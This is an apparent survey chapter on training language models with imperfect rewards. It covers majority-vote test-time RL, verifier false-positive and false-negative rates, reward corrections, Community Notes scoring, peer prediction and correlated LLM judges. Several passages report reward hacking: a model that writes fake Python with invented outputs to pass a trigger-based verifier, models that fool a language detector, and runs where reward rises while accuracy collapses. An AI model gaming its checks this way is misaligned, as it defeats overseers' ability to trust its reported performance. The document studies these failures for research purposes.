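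False corrections in real chats are unlikely to cancel out, because users who know that an answer is right usually continue without saying so. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the Great Wall, the model answers correctly, and 300 of them object because they share the same misconception. If users praise the answer as rarely as they do in WildChat, only about 125 will express approval, so most of the feedback will be false.

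## Majority votes and faulty checkers as reward in mathematics

A chat log seldom shows whether a user's correction was true. In mathematics, a short program can often check a model's final answer against a reference answer, and developers use the result as a reward. But someone has to supply the reference answers, and the program makes mistakes. Some researchers do without reference answers and reward a model for giving the answer it gives most often.

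### How a group of responses becomes a training signal

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several responses to the same question, and a checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response,

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, in proportion to A. If two of eight responses are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. A training step adds up the results for a whole batch of questions before it changes the weights.

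### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL*. The method trains a model on the test questions themselves, without reference answers. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 responses.

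The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of 500 problems. On a test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training, a single response was right more often than the original model's majority vote, so the model had learned to do more than reproduce those votes. On MATH-500, its accuracy was close to that of a copy trained on the true answers to the same questions.

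Results with Qwen models call for some caution. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the same model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. Llama-3.1-8B's gains under Zuo and colleagues' method are therefore better evidence. They were smaller, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME.

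Some of the improvement may also have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut its average response to them from 2,339 tokens to 624. The model may already have been able to solve many of these problems but failed to finish with a clear answer.

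### Wrong labels and mostly right rewards

Most of the votes on AIME 2024 were wrong at the start, so the improvement is puzzling. Part of the explanation is that a wrong label can still produce mostly right rewards. Suppose that four of the 64 responses share a wrong answer, two are right, and the other 58 give various other wrong answers, none of which appears more than three times.

| Responses | Number | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer |
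|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (wrong) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but 58 of the 64 rewards, or 91%, are the same as they would be with the true answer. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, 37% of the labels and 92% of the rewards were correct. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the responses, so even when the label was wrong, most wrong responses differed from it and correctly received a 0.

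The 92% figure is weak evidence that the rewards train the model well. In the example, a checker that rejected every response would give the right reward 62 times out of 64, or 97%, and would teach the model nothing. The four wrong responses that won the vote each get an advantage of +3.9, while the two right ones get −0.26, the same as the other wrong responses. Taken alone, this question trains the model towards a wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that voting reduces all the responses to one winner and discards whatever the minority got right.

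### Why the errors can cancel across a batch

However, all questions in a batch change the same weights, so no question trains the model alone. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to it. On 82% of the 76 questions they examined where the model Qwen3-4B-Base had voted for a wrong answer, the update from the whole batch, including the wrong labels, still made right answers more likely.

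An update is a long list of small changes, one for each weight, and can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Wilson and colleagues split the arrow that results from voting into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β)·G_true + E

G_true is the update that the true answers would have produced on the same responses. The number β measures shrinkage, the share of the true update that voting fails to deliver. E is misdirection, the part at right angles to the true update. Shrinkage acts much like slower training, whereas misdirection moves the model somewhere else. The length of E relative to G_true, written R, follows from

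R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

where B is the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with a wrong label. The typical length of one question's error is s_e, and s_g is that of one question's true update. The last two quantities, ρ_e and ρ_g, measure how far the errors and the true updates of different questions point the same way, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones.

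Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what the researchers measured. The table gives R for errors that are not aligned with each other (ρ_e = 0) and for errors as closely aligned as the true updates (ρ_e = 0.02).

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors | Aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55% | 58% |
| 256 | 26% | 45% |
| 4,096 | 7% | 40% |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number. The true updates share a direction, so their sum soon becomes larger. Aligned errors add up as fast as the true updates, and no batch size brings R below 40%. Randomly flipping a share ε of the rewards is the clearest case of unrelated errors. It shrinks the expected update to (1 − 2ε) of its length, the same factor as for random label noise, without changing its direction.

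### Comparing directions on five models

Wilson and colleagues tested which case describes real votes by measuring the cosine between updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even updates from true answers differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and used the agreement between the two halves' true-answer updates as a benchmark. The last column estimates the cosine between updates from voted and true answers for an unlimited number of questions. Chance can push this estimate slightly above 1.

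| Model | True answers against true answers | Voting against true answers | Estimate for unlimited questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

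On all five models, updates from majority-vote rewards pointed in the same direction as updates from the true answers, within the margin of error. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors on different questions were hardly more aligned with each other than updates from a random reward.

A second experiment kept the number of errors constant and changed only their pattern. The researchers flipped some of the true-answer rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a single rule that rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones. The figures are again estimated cosines with the true update.

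| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With 30% random errors, the result was too noisy to give a margin of error, but it agrees with the formula. When the errors followed a common rule, the same share turned the update slightly away from the true direction, because every error favoured short responses.

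These comparisons leave out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since the true answers then give no direction to compare with. Majority votes are always wrong on the questions the model always got wrong. Including all the questions for Qwen3-4B-Base barely changed the estimated direction (0.985), but it raised the misdirection in the batch from 43% to 75% of the true update's length. A collection with many questions beyond the model's ability would therefore need larger batches.

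### True answers still end ahead

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with votes and once with true answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with true answers. The gap was much wider for the majority answer among 64 responses. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers, so voting had mainly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently.

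Some wrong majority answers became right after training with votes. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. After training, it was right on 13 of these, although the model had not trained on them. Of the 68 majority answers that were right before training, only three became wrong.

Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so poor cancelling within a batch can't explain it. The errors may instead add up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.030, which is small but larger than the 0.001 for random rewards. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst where errors recur across questions, as with popular misconceptions. A developer can't use their measurements to detect this in advance, because computing the misdirection requires the true answers, which the developer doesn't have.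 *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists as an obstacle the lack of a formal framework for judging when such labels are reliable.

### Collapse in longer runs

The runs by Wilson and colleagues lasted only 26 steps, and longer runs have gone badly. Gupta and Joshi report that He and colleagues found that every self-generated reward they studied eventually collapsed on training sets of ordinary size, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, the accuracy of the model's responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

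*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes over successive rounds. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35%, and each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5. After three rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 69% of the time and the right one 18%. The wrong answer is then almost certain to win a vote among 64 responses. More samples won't reveal the problem, because they all come from the same weights and lack the different knowledge that 64 people might bring. In the extreme case, if a model answered "1" to every question, that answer would win every vote.

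Average accuracy can hide this loss. Gupta and Joshi cite results from Hongxiang Lin and colleagues in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while the average accuracy of a single response stayed flat or rose. Presumably the models had become more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

### A proof check or a few true answers

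A small amount of outside evidence prevented collapse in several experiments. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the model's majority vote proposes an answer, and a program then tries to prove it in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, the responses that gave this answer get the reward. If it fails, the method ignores the majority and gives a substitute reward that averages zero across the group, so responses aren't rewarded just for agreeing with the majority.

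Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training on true answers for three models, with average scores over nine benchmarks of 35.40 and 35.56 for one of them. The check can be wrong because Lean verifies only the proof of the formal statement, not whether that statement means the same as the original question. Of the answers the pipeline accepted, 84.5% were correct.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, obtain true answers for a few selected problems and use majority votes for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when the researchers chose them at random. A true answer changes the label only if the vote was wrong. If 30% of the votes on 1,000 problems are wrong, true answers for 200 randomly chosen problems will correct about 60 labels. If the method instead chooses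 200 problems and three quarters of them have wrong votes, the answers will correct 150.

Even a poor outside check can help if it affects how much votes count without deciding which ones to exclude. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a program to give some votes more weight. Only 25% to 39% of the responses the program approved were right, but Gupta and Joshi report that the weighted votes beat plain ones in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every response the program rejected made the results worse.

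### Error rates of a checker

Developers who have reference answers still need a program or a model to compare them with the responses. Such a verifier can accept a wrong response, a false positive, or reject a right one, a false negative. The false-positive rate FP is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and the false-negative rate FN is the share of right responses it rejects. One number combines them:

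J = 1 − FP − FN

Suppose that 40 of 100 responses are right, FP is 10% and FN is 20%. The verifier accepts 32 of the right responses and 6 of the 60 wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.8 for right responses and 0.1 for wrong ones. The difference, 0.7, is J. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only this difference matters, and learning proceeds with about 0.7 of its normal strength. At J = 0, right and wrong responses get the same average reward, as happens when a verifier accepts everything and so has an FP of 100% and an FN of zero. If J is negative, wrong responses get a higher average reward than right ones.

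Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers in unfamiliar notation, such as 12/36 where the key has 1/3, while language models tend to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had an FN of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had an FP of 33.6% and an FN of 16.2%. That gives J = 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

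Two verifiers with the same J aren't always equally good. Rad and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained a model to write programs using a verifier with a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the verifier made no errors.

### A trigger that a model can learn

J is useful only while the error rates stay the same, and training can change them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew all the right answers, so they could add errors to a perfect verifier and measure the true accuracy throughout training.

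In one version, the verifier also accepted any response that contained the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 85.6% accuracy with the perfect verifier but ended at 0.6% with this trigger word. It had learned to write what looked like Python code and invent the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model put the word before an ordinary calculation, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Once nearly every response contained the word, they all earned the same reward, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped.

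Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often responses containing each trigger are correct. They measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage those responses would have under a perfect verifier. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time overall, 50% of the time when it writes "Certainly" and 5% of the time when it writes "python". The conditional advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation, are +0.30 for "Certainly" and −0.15 for "python". Rewarding "Certainly" therefore also reinforces useful habits, while rewarding "python" reinforces bad ones. Triggers that were rare and harmful at the start mostly disappeared before the model could learn to use them.

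The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. If 2% of wrong responses contain the trigger at first, FP is 2% and J is 0.98, which looks excellent. Once every response contains it, FP is 100% and J is 0. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the true number, and accuracy levelled off. When the researchers halved the accepted range, allowing errors on only one side of the true number, the verifier made fewer mistakes but the trained models did worse. The remaining errors probably pushed all the estimates in the same direction.

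False negatives were much less harmful, even in large numbers. One verifier rejected every response in English, which at first included almost all correct answers. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese. The other, OLMo, kept using English but added repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both models then learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

Similar failures happen with verifiers that nobody has deliberately corrupted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the LLM judge tended to accept typical opening phrases, and 94% of the responses became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. But some false positives stay harmless. In one experiment, incomplete software tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new tasks, and the model did not exploit them more over 800 steps.

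Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct calculations.

### Correcting rewards for known errors

If errors are random and their rates known, a developer can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

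(r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7, so an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A right response passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong one passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give. The method requires both error rates, and because it divides by J, it magnifies chance variation when J is small.

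The forward correction requires only FN. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by FN and for a rejected one by FN − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The multiplier averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong responses and doesn't directly change that of right ones. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to one, right responses become more likely.

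To estimate FN, the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected responses. Suppose that a rule-based checker accepts 500 responses and rejects 500, and that the model marks 10 of a sample of 50 rejected responses as correct. About 100 of the 500 rejected responses are then correct, so FN is 100/(500 + 100), or about 17%. This assumes that the model is reliable and that the checker accepts no wrong answers.

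The correction has to come after GRPO compares the responses. Applying it earlier has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.29 and −0.14 the same advantages as 1 and 0.

With real verifiers, the forward correction raised four models' average scores on six mathematics tests by a modest 1.4 to 2.4 points over plain rule-based rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.1 with the correction, 41.1 without it, and 29.6 when an LLM judge gave the rewards directly.

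Cai and colleagues also tested artificial errors that depended on the format of the response. FN was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and FP was 20%. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, even though J was positive for every format and the errors should therefore only have slowed learning. With the two corrections, the model reached 31.2 and 31.9, although both corrections assume constant error rates.

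The two corrections don't work against every pattern of error. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. Nobody has tested either correction against a trigger that the model can learn. In that case the backward correction would need constant updating, and once nearly every response contained the trigger, the formula would divide by J, which would be close to zero.

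## Community Notes and other ways to find truth from disagreeing raters

A developer without an answer key can ask several people, or several different models, instead of relying on one model's votes for its own answers. Some raters will be more reliable than others, but a simple majority vote counts them all equally. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each rater's reliability and the true answers together. They had patient records in mind, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may not be available.

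### Two alternating steps

To weigh raters' answers, we need to know how reliable the raters are, which we can't measure without the true answers. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program for crowdsourced labels, describes how Dawid and Skene handle this problem. They start with a rough guess at the answers, then alternate between estimating how often each rater errs, given the current guess, and estimating the answers again, given those error rates.

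Suppose that raters A, B and C judge five claims. The first guess is the share of raters who call a claim true.

| Claim | A | B | C | First guess that it is true | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | false | false | false | 0% | 4% |
| 3 | true | true | false | 67% | 85% |
| 4 | false | false | true | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | true | false | true | 67% | 74% |

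To estimate A's accuracy, add up the probabilities that A was right on each claim: 1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 4 out of 5, or 80%. The same sum gives 73% for B and 67% for C. (The full method keeps a table of errors for each rater, so it can describe a doctor who misses illnesses but never invents them.)

Each rater's accuracy then gives a weight, the odds that the rater is right, which is 0.80/0.20 = 4 for A, 2.75 for B and 2 for C. On claim 3, A and B say "true" and C says "false", so if true and false claims are equally common, the odds that it is true are 4 × 2.75 / 2 = 5.5, or 85%. Claims 3 and 5 both had two votes out of three, but B's vote now counts for more than C's. The next round starts from the new probabilities, and the process, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", repeats until the numbers barely change.

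### What happens when one rater copies another

It may seem odd that raters' accuracy can come out of their answers alone. The information is in how often they agree. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, and their errors are independent once the true answer is given, they agree at a rate q for which

2q − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If raters A and B judge true-or-false claims independently and are right with probabilities a and b, they agree on a share s of claims, where 2s − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Each factor on the right is the (1 − 2η) of random label noise, since a rater's error rate is η = 1 − a. Three raters give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose A is right 95% of the time, and B and C 70%. Then A agrees with each of the others on 68% of claims, while B and C agree on 58%. From these agreement rates alone, (2a − 1)² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81, so a is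 either 95% or 5%. Both fit because the agreement rates would be the same if A were right 5% of the time, and B and C 30%. To choose between them, the method has to assume that raters are right more often than not, which is doubtful for questions about popular misconceptions.

Now suppose that C stops reading the claims and copies B. The two agree every time, and the same equations give very different results.

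| | Independent raters | C copies B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy of A (really 95%) | 95% | 68% |
| Estimated accuracy of B and C (really 70%) | 70% | 100% |
| Final answers that are right | 95% | 70% |

With independent raters, A's vote outweighs the other two combined, so the method beats a majority vote, which would be right 89% of the time. With copying, the method treats the copied answers as correct and lowers its estimate of A's accuracy for every disagreement, though A is right in 89% of them. Rating more claims would only make the wrong estimates more precise. People who read the same false article can produce the same pattern without any contact.

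### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, deals with one kind of shared error directly. Contributors write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, describes the model that decides which notes the public sees. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

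rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's quality. The last term represents shared viewpoint. It is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The program isn't given the sides in advance, but finds the values of f that best explain which raters vote alike. These values correspond closely to left and right in politics, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

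Only i_n counts towards publication. Suppose 80 raters on the left (f = −1) and 20 on the right (f = +1) rate two notes, and μ + i_u = 0.3 for each rater.

| Note | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all 100 | Quality i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Supported by both sides | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Both notes have the same overall average. But the model can explain the first note's ratings by viewpoint, with f_n = −0.5, which leaves only 0.2 for quality. Another thousand raters on the left would not change that. The actual program also penalises large values, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The penalty is five times as heavy for i_n as for f_n, so the program favours viewpoint as the explanation. The penalty also keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

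A note becomes public if i_n is at least 0.40 and counts as unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings. *Birdwatch* gave these thresholds in 2022, and *Algorithmic Intervention* still uses them. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) notes that X has since added other safeguards, including one that looks for cliques of raters. These safeguards matter because organised voting does happen. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its helpful status after a Telegram channel asked its 160,000 subscribers to vote it down.

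### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Allen and colleagues found in 2024 that 97% of the notes they studied were entirely accurate, which is the best-known accuracy figure. It covers only notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, topics on which good sources are easy to find. More recent research mostly measures whether notes are approved, how fast they appear and how many posts they reach.

A *Nature Communications* study of 237,180 noted posts and their reposts found that Community Notes slowed a post's spread once they were attached, but often came too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes the study.

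X opened the system to notes written by AI in September 2025, partly to speed it up, but people still rate the notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers helped to raise the number of notes shown each day by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, X's own AI writer, which runs on the language model Grok, wrote 52% of the notes shown. When it and another writer both proposed a note for the same post, its note came first 60% of the time. But the median post was already about three hours old when it entered the largest list that AI writers choose from, because users first have to signal that something is wrong.

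Of the posts with a public note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI and 30% had notes proposed only by people, so AI and people each reach posts that the other doesn't. Most proposed notes never become public. Among people's notes with at least ten ratings or a settled status, 10.4% did.

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an independent test with their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher on average, though the difference was small on the right. But only 13% of the AI's notes became public, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI's notes usually came later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51), and fewer ratings lower a note's score. When Li and Bakker recomputed the scores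 using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

None of these comparisons tested whether the notes were accurate. X trains its AI writer on past helpfulness ratings, which makes them a kind of reward, like thumbs-up votes in ChatGPT. Requiring support from raters on both sides makes it harder to succeed by flattering one side, but an AI writer could still learn to sound neutral and well sourced without being right more often.

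### Why agreement across viewpoints is not proof

Political bias pushes the two sides in opposite directions, so it seldom makes both approve the same false note. Suppose people on one side approve 80% of the notes that suit them, true or false, while people on the other side approve 50% of those notes when they are true and 10% when they are false. A rating from the first side then gives no evidence about whether such a note is true, but approval from one rater on each side multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.5/0.1, or 5.

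Agreement between political opponents doesn't help catch a nonpolitical error that both sides share. If both believe that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun, they will approve a note that says so as readily as a true one, and their agreement multiplies the odds that the note is true by 1, leaving them unchanged. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the model describes each rater's viewpoint with a single number, so it can also miss a second division, such as one between countries or religions.

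A correction may be right even if no note appears. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI writer to correct them and reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that a note can be accurate and neutrally worded and still not be published. The threshold keeps out many true statements that one side dislikes.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Community Notes learns who usually disagrees from a long record of ratings. Drazen Prelec, an economist, found a way to find the truth from a single question by asking people for their own answer and their estimate of how many others will give the same answer.

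The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much larger and better known, so the majority often gets this wrong. Suppose that 65 of 100 people say yes. They see no reason for doubt and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg and that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes.

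| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.5% | 65% | −11.5 points |
| No | 23.5% | 35% | +11.5 points |

The correct answer, "No", loses the vote, but more people choose it than the group predicted. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer whose share of the vote most exceeds its predicted share, which here is "No". The rule works because people who know the right answer can also predict that others will get it wrong, while the people who get it wrong can't foresee that others will choose the right answer.

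Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, turns the same idea into a payment for honesty. A person who gives answer k earns

ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

where x_k is the share of people who gave answer k and y_k the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. The second part adds up over all answers j, with p_j as the person's own prediction, and is highest when the prediction is exactly right. In the example, "no" earns 0.42 for the answer and loses 0.01 for the prediction. "Yes" loses 0.16 and 0.06. Under Prelec's assumptions, the best strategy when everyone else is honest is to be honest too, even for questions that have no checkable answer.

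One of those assumptions is that people draw sensible conclusions about others from their own beliefs. If they don't, the rule can fail badly. Suppose that 3% of people think the Earth is flat and everyone else guesses that only 1% do. Even if the believers guess 10%, the average prediction is below 1.3%. That is less than the actual 3%, so the rule selects "flat" as the answer. The rule also needs somebody to know the answer. If all 100 people wrongly answer Philadelphia, the right answer gets no votes and can't be surprisingly popular.

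### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Bayesian truth serum is a type of peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. The simplest version would pay two people whenever they agree, but both could then earn the full amount by writing "true" every time without reading anything, a problem known as uninformative agreement.

A better version pays for information. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a rule with three roles. A source gives an answer A_s, a target gives an answer A_t, and an expert predicts the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source earns

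ln P(A_t | A_s) − ln P(A_t)

which is positive if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict.

Suppose that half of all claims are true and that two readers each judge 80% of them correctly, independently. If one says "true", the probability that the other does too rises from 50% to 68%. On average, a reader who reports honestly scores 0.07, and one who reports the opposite of what they think scores −0.21. If both always write "true" and the expert knows it, the expert predicts "true" with certainty both before and after seeing either report, so both readers score ln 1 = 0.

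That last step depends on the expert, because one who still assumes honest readers would give a reward of 0.31 for each pair of empty "true" reports, more than four times the reward for honesty. Readers can also agree on something real but irrelevant, such as length. If both call every long text true and every short one false, and half the texts are long, each report predicts the other perfectly and earns ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty earns the highest reward among all stable patterns of behaviour, but they assume participants can only report or disguise their own answers, so the proof doesn't cover readers who switch to judging by length.

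### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to train and test language models on 37,079 questions from 85 fields. The questions had known correct answers, but the method didn't use them. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. The second round recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter LLM to judge which answers were good.

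The small expert model only had to identify which answers helped predict others, so it didn't need the correct answers. In tests of whether scores could identify deceptive models, LLM judges did worse than random guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

However, three of the four copies in the training experiment answered honestly, so a deceptive answer stood out. The theorems also cover only a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. A misconception that all the copies had learned from the same training text would cause the same problem as collusion without any intent to deceive, because the copies' answers would predict each other very well. For cases where participants and experts hold different beliefs, the researchers suggest a large and varied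 pool of both. This raises the question of how varied today's models are.

### Nine judges worth about two

Developers often use panels of LLM judges in the hope that models from different companies make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study by a researcher at Apple, reports that nine such judges carry about two effective votes. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites this figure.

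Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people on each pair. For every two judges, Kohli measured how strongly their errors were correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The average was φ = 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

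n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

As the number of judges k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would be equivalent to three independent ones. Five judges are already equivalent to 1.96 independent ones.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the majority, at 70.7%, as one would expect when raters share errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

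Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated of all. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models agreed on a defensible reading that most people didn't choose. But on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the right answer is clearer, the nine models were still worth only 1.99 independent votes.

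Later studies with other models found the same problem.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, product descriptions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

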